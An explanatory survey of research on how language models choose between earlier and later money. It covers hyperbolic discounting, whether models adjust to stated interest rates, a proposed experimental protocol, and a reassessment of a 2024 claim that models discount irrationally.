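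increase in monthly spending = (1 / a) × ln[(1 − e^(−a × later sum)) / (1 − e^(−a × sum now))]

| Value of a | Increase after 1 month | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.124 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.010 | 26.30 | 103.80 | 151.30 |
| 0.0031 | 90.30 | 371.20 | 570.70 |

Noor emphasises the tiny increases in the first row, which uses an estimate from US consumption data. But that value of a implausibly makes a million dollars worth only 18 percent more to this person than 15 dollars. The last row is more believable, since an undergraduate might well expect to spend 371 dollars a month more in a year's time. Noor accepts that some studies imply lower values of a, which would require drastic increases.

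Poor forecasts could also lead to real reversals. Someone who is short of money and wrongly expects each year that the next will be easier will keep planning to wait, then keep taking the money early. None of this applies to a model choosing for a company with steady cash flow, or for a user whose cash flow the prompt doesn't describe.

### Difficulty in evaluating delays

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that the discount rate implied by people's money choices falls as the delay grows mostly because people make mistakes. Working out what 80 dollars in two years is worth today is hard, so people approximate, and their answers respond too little to the length of the delay.

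For example, suppose someone wants to discount at 6 percent a year but treats every delay as halfway between its true length and two years. They treat one month as 12.5 months, so they require $106.26 in a month to give up $100 now, which implies an annual rate of 107 percent. They treat five years as 3.5 years, which implies an annual rate of 4.2 percent.

To test this explanation, Enke and colleagues removed the delay. They asked participants to value immediate payments that had been reduced several times, such as 50 dollars cut by 4 percent 12 times in a row, which leaves 30.64 dollars. Participants undervalued sums that shrank once or twice and overvalued sums that shrank many times, so their answers formed a hyperbolic pattern even without a delay. Participants who made larger errors also tended to discount more hyperbolically in real choices about time, with a correlation of 0.34. Enke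 and colleagues estimate that valuation errors caused 85 percent of the fall in impatience in their data.

One result doesn't fit this explanation. People became more patient when both payments moved further into the future, and this effect did not depend on how unsure they were of their answers. The effect was also absent from the shrinking task. A curve fitted across different delays mixes the pull of immediate money with calculation errors, so Enke and colleagues recommend measuring that pull by moving both dates, and their advice also applies to models.

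An experimenter could also give a model the shrinking task. If the model correctly calculates 30.64 dollars but its discount rate still falls in choices about time, difficulty with the arithmetic is an unlikely cause. Another possible cause is that the model imitates people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, a model explaining its switching point described hyperbolic discounting as a common pattern in such choices. This explanation may not give the true cause of the model's answer, but it shows that the model associated the task with research on people.

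### Hyperbolic curves in more capable models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months. They estimated the indifference amount at each delay and fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to the results. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's results closely, but the exponential curve did not. Among the models with consistent curves, those with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have better hyperbolic fits and worse exponential ones.

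Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models "place considerable weight on future value", because hyperbolic discounting gives more weight to long-term outcomes. Hyperbolic discounting gives this extra weight only when the two curves being compared agree at a shorter delay. The table shows the value today of 1,000 dollars for three choosers.

| Chooser | 1 month | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
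| Exponential, 6% a year | 995.16 | 943.40 | 747.26 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.06 a year | 995.02 | 943.40 | 769.23 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 a year | 923.08 | 500.00 | 166.67 |

The last chooser discounts hyperbolically and gives the future very little weight. The heroin users in Kirby's research were also scored on a hyperbolic curve, but theirs was far steeper.

The fits for GPT-4o suggest steep discounting. On a payment of 1,000 dollars, when k is 0.06, an exponential curve that meets the hyperbola at zero and five years stays within 8 dollars of it in between, so both curves would fit such a model well. When k is 1, the gap reaches 199 dollars. If a hyperbola fits closely over 60 months and an exponential curve fits poorly, the model probably discounts at a rate well above ordinary interest rates.

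The exponential fits got worse as models became more capable, which is harder to explain. Less random answers would have improved both the exponential and the hyperbolic fits. If difficulty with arithmetic caused the hyperbolic curves, more capable models should have shown them less. Imitation of human answers explains the trend better. Bini and colleagues also found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, although GPT-4's answers about delay were an exception.

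### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this discounting experiment on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the broader method to seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices that the researchers had set aside. But the choices concerned religions, animals, countries and policies, so the result is not evidence about the shape of a discount curve.

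Rankings that are stable in one setting may not carry over to another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences among countries changed with the deployment context. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports that time preferences also vary across contexts, and treats the shape of models' discount curves as an open question.

The rates that Fish and colleagues measured for 16 models, listed earlier, are the closest substitute for a replication. If a model discounts hyperbolically, its rate should keep falling as the delay grows. The rate fell for 14 of the models between delays of one month and one year, but it rose for 12 of them between one year and five years. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

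GPT-4o's rate more than halved between one month and one year, then barely changed up to five years. Beyond the first few months, this is much flatter than the steep hyperbola that GPT-4o's fits in *Utility Engineering* suggest. The prompts may account for the difference. Fish and colleagues asked the model to choose for a user and explain its reasoning, while the standard prompt in *Utility Engineering* asked which state of the world it preferred and allowed only "A" or "B". The high one-month rate also means requiring only about 59 cents more to wait a month for 100 dollars than the one-year rate would, which even a slight inconvenience could justify.

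## Testing whether a model's choices change with interest rates

A model that discounts at 5 percent a year over every delay would pass most of the checks described so far, but it could still lose money for its principal when interest rates change. Suppose the principal has ample savings and no debts, so waiting a year is better than taking 100 dollars now whenever the later payment exceeds what 100 dollars would grow to in the bank. The table shows what happens if the model switches to waiting at 105 dollars, whatever the interest rate.

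| Saving rate | Correct switching amount | The model's mistake | Cost of that mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | Turns down 103 | 2 dollars |
| 5% | 105 | None | 0 |
| 9% | 109 | Accepts 107 | 2 dollars |

When savings pay 5 percent, this model gives the same answers as one that looks up the saving rate and uses it. Its answers are right by coincidence, but an experimenter who asks questions only at that saving rate can't discover this. Most of the default rates in *EconEvals* were close to recent American interest rates, which could also be a coincidence. To find out, an experimenter has to change the interest rates and see whether the model's answers change.

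### Four ways to change the prompt

Researchers use "interest rate" for several different things they vary in a prompt, and each calls for a different response.

| Change to the prompt | Example | Rational response |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the offered return | The later payment rises from 106 to 112 dollars | Be more willing to wait, but keep the same indifference amount |
| Instruct the model to use a rate | "Use 7 percent a year" | Switch at 107 dollars |
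| State the principal's own rates | Savings pay 5 percent and loans cost 12 | Switch somewhere between 105 and 112 dollars |
| Give only a date or country | "It is 1981 in the United States" | Estimate the rates at that time and place, then use them |

The model that always switches at 105 dollars would respond correctly to a higher offered return and might also follow an instruction to use 7 percent. Neither result would show that it adjusts to market rates without being told which rate to use.

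### When the market range moves

Suppose a principal can save at 1 percent and borrow at 8 percent. The market range for 100 dollars now is then 101 to 108 dollars in a year. If both rates rise by four percentage points, the range becomes 105 to 112 dollars.

| Later offer | Savings 1%, loans 8% | Savings 5%, loans 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 100.50 | Take the 100 | Take the 100 |
| 103 | Either | Take the 100 |
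| 106 | Either | Either |
| 110 | Wait | Either |
| 114 | Wait | Wait |

A model that used to wait for 103 dollars should now take the 100 dollars, and one that already took the 100 should still take it. Because the two ranges overlap, no offer requires every chooser to reverse its choice.

How far the indifference amount should move depends on the principal's own rate, which is the return they would require for waiting if they neither saved nor borrowed. If that rate falls outside the market range, the nearer end of the range applies instead.

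| Principal's own rate | Indifference amount before | Indifference amount after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 101 | 105 | 4 |
| 3% | 103 | 105 | 2 |
| 6% | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| 10% | 108 | 110 | 2 |
| 15% | 108 | 112 | 4 |

A model that switches at 106 dollars both times may therefore be serving its principal well. The experimenter has to describe the principal's finances to get a definite prediction. If the principal has ample savings, the right response to an offer of 103 dollars changes from waiting to taking the 100 when interest rates rise. If the principal is paying off a loan at the borrowing rate, the same change happens with an offer of 110 dollars.

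### Evidence on offered returns

The best-known experiment that varies the return for waiting is *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, which used models from 2023. Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants paid in tokens. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and more tokens up to three years later. The return for waiting ranged from 5 to 200 percent a year, and Goli and Singh asked every question in 22 languages.

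GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22 percent of the time, and this share barely changed with the return. Over the longest delay, it chose an offer of 27,000 tokens about as often as an offer of 1,157. GPT-4 chose the later payment less often overall, 16 percent of the time, but more often when the return was higher. When GPT-4 had to reason step by step before answering, the share rose to 34.5 percent and increased more sharply with the return.

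GPT-4 still looked very impatient. Its fitted discount rates were roughly 170 to 220 percent a year without reasoning and 120 to 150 percent with it. Tokens have no market interest rate, so nobody can say what rate would have been right. When the choices were in dollars and the prompts in English, the fitted rate was 119 percent, far above any ordinary borrowing rate.

The language of the question also affected GPT-4's choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, it chose the later payment 29 percent of the time in Malay but only 4.9 percent in Russian for the same offers. An experimenter who changed the country and the language together could therefore mistake an effect of language for a response to local interest rates.

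GPT-4's written reasons often mentioned other ways to invest the tokens. Goli and Singh found that as the offered return rose, GPT-4 discussed these alternatives less and urgent needs more. This makes sense because a very high return leaves little reason to look for a better investment. But the prompt gave no rate of return for the alternatives, so the experiment could not test whether GPT-4 would compare the offer with such a rate.

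Later models generally respond to offered returns. All 16 models in *EconEvals* switched at amounts well inside the range of offers, so they must have taken the size of the later payment into account. Some small open models are less reliable. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B often responded more weakly to delays and premiums than Llama models did, and sometimes irregularly.

### Evidence on instructed rates

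Fish and colleagues tested whether models can apply a rate that the user specifies. They used their usual choice between 100 dollars now and a later payment, but added that the user wanted decisions consistent with a stated annual rate, continuously compounded, which ranged from 1 to 20 percent. For each rate and delay, they tested up to four later payments close to the correct switching amount, two below it and two above.

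At 10 percent over five years, for example, 100 dollars now is worth 164.87 dollars later with continuous compounding, so the model had to turn down 163 and 164 dollars but wait for 165 and 166. A model that ignored the instruction and kept discounting at 5 percent would wait for all four amounts and get two of the choices wrong. A model that compounded yearly instead of continuously would switch at 161.05 dollars and make the same two mistakes.

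The 15 models tested scored between 0.94 and 1.00, where 1.00 means every answer was correct. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 1.00 after rounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest. With scores this high, none of the models could have ignored the instruction or consistently used the wrong compounding.

This result shows that a model can apply a rate it is given, but not which rate it uses by default. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and o4-mini both scored 1.00, yet their default rates were 11.3 and 3.9 percent. The instruction also removed the hardest part of a real decision, which is working out whether to use the rate on the user's savings account, the rate on their credit card or some other rate.

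Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, draw the same distinction for investment risk, between a model's default preference and its reasoning toward a goal someone has specified. They also show that developers can change the default. They trained an open model to show chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those levels. Similar training might move a model's default discount rate from 11 percent to 5 percent, but a model that always used 5 percent would still be wrong whenever market rates moved far enough from that.

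### Evidence on stated market rates

The most direct test of whether a model responds sensibly to interest rates is to tell it the rates at which its principal can save and borrow, then measure how its choices between dated payments change. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, though several studies come close.

*A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis* (2025) had five models divide consumption between two periods, once with a stated formula for well-being and once by intuition. It then used the models to simulate a tax on interest income, which lowers what savers earn. But the amount a model spends is a poor measure of whether it responds correctly to interest rates. Suppose a person has 100 dollars to divide between two years, cares equally about both, and gains equally from equal percentage rises in spending. They should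 spend 50 dollars this year at any interest rate, because a higher rate makes saving more rewarding but also reduces how much they need to save, and the two effects cancel. Choices between payments on different dates avoid this problem, since a higher interest rate never makes waiting for a fixed payment more attractive.

Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended saving more and investing less in stocks when a prompt mentioned uncertainty about the economy. This caution is sensible, and it shows that economic news in a prompt can change a model's advice. But it doesn't show that the model responds to interest rates, because someone who fears losing their job has a reason to save more even if rates stay the same.

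Research on language models and inflation has mostly examined the models' answers about inflation. *Inflation attitudes of large language models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2026) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo information about prices and the characteristics of people in a British survey, then compared its answers with theirs. A model could forecast inflation well and still ignore interest rates when choosing between payments. But other experiments could also use a model whose training data ends before the period being tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021, before British inflation surged, so the model could not recall what happened next.

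### Evidence on places, dates and roles

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Ali Mazyaki and colleagues told 12 models that they were people living in Iran, the United States or Europe, and asked them the eight questions about small sums described earlier. None of the models changed its answers with the location.

The experiment could not have detected ordinary differences between local interest rates, so this result doesn't show that the models ignored them. The smallest nonzero reward for waiting was about 144 percent a year, so someone who can earn 4 percent on savings and someone who can earn 100 percent should answer all eight questions identically. The payments were also in cents in every condition, so a person able to hold dollars would have little reason to use local rates.

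The same study tested prompts that told models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted strongly in the intended direction. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented, but its answers to the same question varied widely, so this may have been noise. Because these prompts give no interest rate, they can test whether a model shifts in the right direction but not whether it shifts by the right amount.

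DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini also favoured earlier money when the prompt described a national disaster, and later money when they played a finance minister. Scarcity is a good reason to want money sooner, so the disaster result may reflect need rather than interest rates. Roles also affected two Qwen models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, where their questionnaire scores were about 1.6 times as high when they played a heroin user. A test of interest rates should therefore keep the role the same.

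Naming a different country can change a model's answers when the answer scale has small enough steps. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models how much money would compensate a user for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They varied only the user's country, using 193 in total, and offered sums from $1 to $25 in 50-cent steps. Averaged across the models, the required payment was $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa.

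For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a country's mean income accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation between countries, so these two models seem to have used the country's name to estimate what an hour is worth there. Mistral-Large-3 was much less consistent, and under one wording it required 25 dollars in every country. But the value of an hour depends on wages, so these results don't show that any model would use a country's name to estimate its interest rates.

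No experiment appears to have changed only the date. The United States in 1981 and in 2021 would make a good comparison, because the market ranges calculated earlier for those two years do not overlap.

### A protocol for the missing test

An experimenter could run the missing test by asking a model to choose for a user between 10,000 dollars today and a larger sum in exactly one year. The prompt should state that both payments are certain, tax-free and automatic, and that the user can save or borrow at the stated rates without fees or tax. The amounts are large enough that any remaining effort for the user is unimportant.

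The later payment would range from 10,000 to 11,500 dollars in steps of 50. The experimenter would ask about each amount 20 times in separate conversations and swap the order of the options in half of them. Each version of the prompt would need 620 answers. The experimenter should also vary the order of the saving and borrowing rates, in case the model relies on whichever comes first.

The table gives the expected indifference amounts.

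| User's finances | Savings 1%, loans 8% | Savings 5%, loans 12% | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample savings, no debts | 10,100 | 10,500 | 400 |
| No savings, paying off a loan at the stated rate | 10,800 | 11,200 | 400 |
| No savings or debts | 10,100 to 10,800 | 10,500 to 11,200 | 0 to 400 |
| Finances not described, and the percentages describe rainfall and library visits | The model's default | The same default | 0 |

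The last row is a control for irrelevant numbers, since irrelevant material in a prompt can affect a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster found, for example, that adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly models preferred one of the other two.

Another control is to tell the model to discount at 5 percent, compounded yearly. If it then fails to switch to the later payment at 10,500 dollars, a failure in the main test may come from poor arithmetic. The experimenter should also run the prompt without any percentages to measure the model's default choices.

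Judging the model requires checking its indifference amounts as well as the size of the shift between them. A model that averages the saving and borrowing rates would switch at 10,450 dollars before the rate change and at 10,850 dollars after it. The shift is 400 dollars, as expected, but a user with ample savings should switch at 10,100 dollars and then at 10,500 dollars.

To test the effect of a date, the experimenter would remove the stated rates and set the choice in the United States in 1981 or 2021, with later payments up to about 12,500 dollars. The indifference amount should be at least 542 dollars higher for 1981 than for 2021, because the two market ranges are that far apart. In a separate conversation, the experimenter would ask the model for the interest rates on savings and loans in each year. If the model gives the correct rates but its choices don't change with the year, it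 has failed to apply them. If it gives the wrong rates, letting it look them up may correct its choices.

### Telling use from copying

A model that sees "5 percent" in a prompt might switch at 10,500 dollars because it has worked out what the user could earn, or because it has simply added the nearest percentage to the sum. Four variations can separate these explanations:

- **Change the user but keep the numbers.** With savings at 5 percent and loans at 12, a user with ample savings should switch at 10,500 dollars and one paying off a loan at 11,200. A model that always copies the same number would switch at the same amount for both.
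- **Leave out the percentage.** If the prompt explains that a 4,000-dollar deposit grows to 4,200 in a year, the user with savings should still switch at 10,500.
- **State a monthly rate.** A loan at 1 percent a month costs 12.68 percent over a year, so a user paying it off should switch at 11,268 dollars. A model that copies the 1 percent would switch at 10,100, and one that multiplies it by 12 would switch at 11,200.
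- **Change the delay.** At 5 percent a year, the user with savings should require 11,025 dollars to wait two years. A model that copies the 5 percent would still switch at 10,500.

The results would also show where a model is safe to use. A bank could rely on a model that uses stated rates correctly but cannot infer them from a date, because the bank can put a customer's current rates into every prompt. The same model could assume the wrong rates when advising a user who doesn't mention any.

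## Reassessing a published finding that language models discount irrationally

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered language models a choice between money now and 1,000 dollars later, and judged them "much more irrational than rational" in how they discounted the later payment. They also accepted that there is no agreed rational discount rate, because the right one depends on interest rates and other economic conditions. Both claims can be true if the models discounted so steeply that no realistic interest rate would justify their choices.

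### The experiment

Each prompt offered a choice between 1,000 dollars after a delay of one month to 50 years and an immediate sum between 0 and 1,000 dollars. One prompt offered 1,000 dollars in a month or 920 dollars now. There were 217 combinations of sum and delay, which is consistent with 31 sums at each of seven delays. Ross and colleagues gave each combination to each model 100 times at a temperature of 1, collecting 21,700 answers per model.

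The prompt told the model that it had two monetary options, had to choose one and could not ask follow-up questions. It didn't mention a user, a date, a country or an interest rate. The model copied out its chosen option before giving a reason, so it did not reason in writing before choosing.

For each delay, Ross and colleagues found the immediate sum at which a model chose the immediate and delayed options equally often. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to each model's sums and compared its steepness, k, with that of the people in *Subjective Probability and Delay*. That 1991 study, by Howard Rachlin, Andres Raineri and David Cross, used the same range of delays.

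### Six of the nine models failed the entry test

Before fitting a curve, Ross and colleagues checked whether each model valued 1,000 dollars less as the delay grew, and whether it preferred some money to none. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed both checks, so the finding of steep discounting covers only these three models, all now old.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two versions of Llama 2 failed because they sometimes preferred $0 now to $1,000 later. The smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral 7B failed because their valuations did not fall steadily as the delay increased.

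Ross and colleagues give an example of the second kind of failure. A model might value 1,000 dollars in 20 years at 50 dollars today, but 1,000 dollars in 50 years at 100 dollars today. The first answer implies an annual discount rate of 16.2 percent and the second 4.7 percent. Either rate could suit somebody, but giving both answers is a mistake because the same sum should not be worth more today if it arrives 30 years later.

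The six excluded models made the clearest errors in the experiment because they chose nothing over 1,000 dollars, which loses money at any interest rate. A high k is an error only for some principals.

The three remaining models gave fairly stable answers. Changing the order and labels of the options shifted GPT-4 Turbo's choices slightly, and setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference to any model. The hyperbola fitted GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo closely, with R² values (the share of variation the curve accounts for) of 0.99 and 0.97. It fitted Gemini 1.0 Pro poorly, with an R² of 0.57, so a single k summarizes that model's choices badly.

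### The comparison with people

All three models discounted more steeply than the people in Rachlin's study. *Examining LLMs in Economic Settings* (Ross, 2024), a master's thesis from the same research programme, also reports stronger discounting than in humans. The thesis found stronger loss aversion than in humans and the paper found weaker, so the discounting result is one of the more consistent ones. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* offers more independent support, having found GPT-4 less patient than people in a different set of choices.

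Rachlin's participants chose between imaginary payments and might have been less patient with real ones. Madden, Begotka and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Delay Discounting of Real and Hypothetical Rewards*. Twenty college students made the same choices about 10 dollars twice, once with imaginary money and once with real money, where each student received one of their choices, drawn at random. The median answers gave a k of 0.0042 per day for imaginary money and 0.0044 for real money, and the difference was not significant. A sample of 20 could miss a modest effect, but the study gives no reason to think that imaginary payments explain the gap between people and models.

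A difference in procedure is harder to dismiss. Madden and colleagues followed Rachlin's method, in which a participant sees the immediate sums in descending and then ascending order, and the experimenter averages the two switching points. Someone working through an ordered list can remember where they switched last time, whereas the models saw one pair of options at a time.

Even a perfect comparison would show only that the models differ from people. If the curve fitted to their choices holds for larger sums, the students in Madden's study who chose between real amounts of money would have needed about $261 in a year to give up $100 now.

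### From k to an annual rate

Ross and colleagues plot the fitted values of k but do not list them, and they do not state in the text whether k is per month or per year. A payment of 1,000 dollars in a year is worth 625 dollars today if k is 0.05 per month, and 952 dollars if k is 0.05 per year. The comparison with people requires both curves to use the same unit.

The human curve still gives a useful minimum. Rachlin's students had a k of about 0.014 per month, and the models discounted more steeply. With the delay t in years and k per month, the implied annual rate is:

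(1 + 12 × k × t)^(1/t) − 1

The table applies this to the human curve and to three steeper curves, chosen for illustration.

| k per month | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 (Rachlin's students) | 18.2% | 16.8% | 10.4% | 4.6% |
| 0.05 | 79.6% | 60.0% | 21.5% | 7.1% |
| 0.2 | 792% | 240% | 38.0% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 409,500% | 1,200% | 61.5% | 13.7% |

In 2023, the year before the paper appeared, an American could earn about 5.1 percent on one-year Treasuries and borrow from a bank at about 11.9 percent. The discount rate of Rachlin's students at a one-year delay would be too high for that person, but it would fall between the saving and borrowing rates of someone whose cheapest loan is a credit card at 22.36 percent. A model can therefore be more impatient than the students without being too impatient for everyone.

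A chooser with a k of 1 per month would take 501 dollars now over 1,000 dollars in a month, which is extremely impatient. But a hyperbolic chooser's discount rate falls with delay, so the same k gives only 13.7 percent a year in the 50-year column, less than one-year Treasuries paid in 1981.

A curve can fit a model's answers closely and still give the wrong rate at short delays. Suppose the answers exactly match a curve with a k of 0.05 at six months and at 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 years, but at one month the model switches at 990 dollars instead of the 952 that the curve predicts. R² would still be above 0.99, because 38 dollars is small compared with the differences between the other answers. But the model's true one-month rate would be 12.8 percent, while the curve would give 79.6 percent. Anyone calling a model irrational at short delays should use the sums at which it actually switched.

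### Which delays could support the verdict

Ross and colleagues could reply that they don't need to know the right interest rate, because some rates are too high for any economic environment. A doctor can likewise tell that 300 kilograms is too much without knowing a patient's ideal weight. The argument is good in principle, but it helps less when the delay is long, because the present value of a distant payment varies enormously across ordinary interest rates.

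| Delay before the 1,000 dollars | Value today at 1% | At 4% | At 10% | At 22.36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 999 | 997 | 992 | 983 |
| 1 year | 990 | 962 | 909 | 817 |
| 10 years | 905 | 676 | 386 | 133 |
| 50 years | 608 | 141 | 9 | 0.04 |

At one month, all four values are within 16 dollars of each other, so a critic can judge many choices without knowing the principal's exact rates. Taking 920 dollars now over 1,000 in a month implies an annual rate of 172 percent. Someone who can borrow at 22.36 percent would do better to borrow 920 dollars now, wait for the 1,000, repay about 936 and keep 64. Even at 4 percent a month, they would repay 957 dollars and keep 43.

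Some people could still sensibly take the 920 dollars. They might need money now and either be unable to borrow or have to pay 10 percent a month in interest, or they might think there is more than an 8 percent chance that they won't be paid later.

Whether a discount rate is rational also depends on the currency. In Brazil in early 1992, prices rose by about 25 percent a month, so 800 cruzeiros bought as much as 1,000 would buy a month later. A discount rate of more than 1,300 percent a year was then an ordinary allowance for inflation. Ross and colleagues' prompts used dollars, so such inflation can't justify their models' discounting, but the Brazilian example shows that "no environment" is too strong unless the critic names a currency.

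At a one-year delay, the argument still holds for models that discount steeply. A model that chooses 600 dollars now over 1,000 in a year is discounting at 67 percent, and a principal with any ordinary loan would lose money by following it. Choosing 850 dollars now implies a rate of 17.6 percent, which is too high for the bank borrower but acceptable for the cardholder.

The argument is much weaker for a delay of ten years. The values in the table range from 133 to 905 dollars, and most principals have no borrowing rate to set an upper limit, because few lenders would advance cash against a payment a decade away.

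When the choice is between money now and 1,000 dollars in 50 years, market rates can justify almost any switching point below 608 dollars. A principal who could earn 10 percent a year throughout should take 9 dollars now, while one who could earn only 1 percent should refuse anything under 608. A middle-aged person also has a good chance of dying before the money arrives, which is another reason to accept less now. A model that takes 20 dollars now is discounting at only 8.1 percent a year, even though the choice may look absurdly impatient.

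The experiment could hardly have detected an indefensible rate at this delay. If the smallest sum above zero was 1 dollar, a model that took it would have shown only that its annual rate was above 14.8 percent.

### Which parts of the verdict stand

The claim that the models were less patient than people still holds for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. It is weaker for Gemini 1.0 Pro because the curve fits that model's data poorly.

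GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo probably also discounted future money too steeply for an American who could get an ordinary bank loan, at least at a delay of one year. If their curves were steeper than the students', their choices implied a required return of more than 16.8 percent, while the bank charged about 11.9 percent. Such a user would have lost money by following those choices. This is a serious fault in a financial assistant, but a narrower one than irrationality.

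A k above the human value is not enough to support the broader claim that no plausible interest rate could justify the models' choices. That claim would hold if the models switched far below 960 dollars at a one-month delay, because waiting would then be better even for someone borrowing at 4 percent a month. Publishing the switching point for each delay would settle the matter. At 25 and 50 years, a steeper curve shows at most that the models differed from people.

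The prompts also asked the model to choose for itself, whereas Ross and colleagues have in mind models that help people make financial decisions. A model without savings, debts or needs has no rational range of its own. In their gambling experiments, GPT-4 behaved differently when advising a teenager or a senior citizen than when playing the role of one. Ross and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for delayed payments, so GPT-4 might have given more patient advice than its own choices suggest.

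The answer format could have had a similar effect. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, GPT-4 chose the later payment about twice as often when it reasoned step by step first. The newer models described earlier explained their reasoning before choosing for a user, and most of them also had much lower discount rates. The finding that language models discount irrationally should therefore not be extended to these models.

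### A reporting template

Readers can check a claim that a language model discounts irrationally only if the study reports seven things. The table lists them and gives the details of each for this experiment.

| Item | What a study should report | Ross, Kim and Lo's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Whose money it is, with their savings, debts and needs | Nobody named; the model chose for itself |
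| Date | When the test took place, and any date, country and currency in the prompt | Published in 2024; prompts in dollars, with no date or country |
| Range | The lowest and highest rational switching points at each delay | None given; for an American bank borrower in 2023, 894 to 952 dollars now against 1,000 in a year |
| Measured rate | The implied annual rate at each delay, with its compounding and margin of error | k plotted with confidence intervals, but no annual rates; probably above 16.8 percent at one year for the two GPT-4 models |
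| Consistency | Results of checks that hold at any interest rate, including for excluded models | Six of nine models failed; small effect of option order on GPT-4 Turbo; no test of whether models keep to plans |
| Response to stated rates | How far the switching point moves when the principal's saving and borrowing rates change | Not tested |
| Exact charge | The error, the people it would harm and the delays at which it occurs | Published charge: "much more irrational than rational". Supported charge: GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo discounted more steeply than people, and probably too steeply for a bank borrower at one year |

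The range should be listed separately for each delay, because the experimenter also needs it to choose which sums to offer. For the bank borrower in 2023, the rational switching points at one month run from about 990.70 to 995.90 dollars. A list of immediate sums in ten-dollar steps would jump from 990 to 1,000 and include no sum within that range. It could show that a model that takes 920 dollars is too impatient, but it could not distinguish a model that switches at 992 from one that is slightly too patient or too impatient. Steps of 50 cents between 980 and 1,000 dollars would be fine enough and would need only 41 offers.
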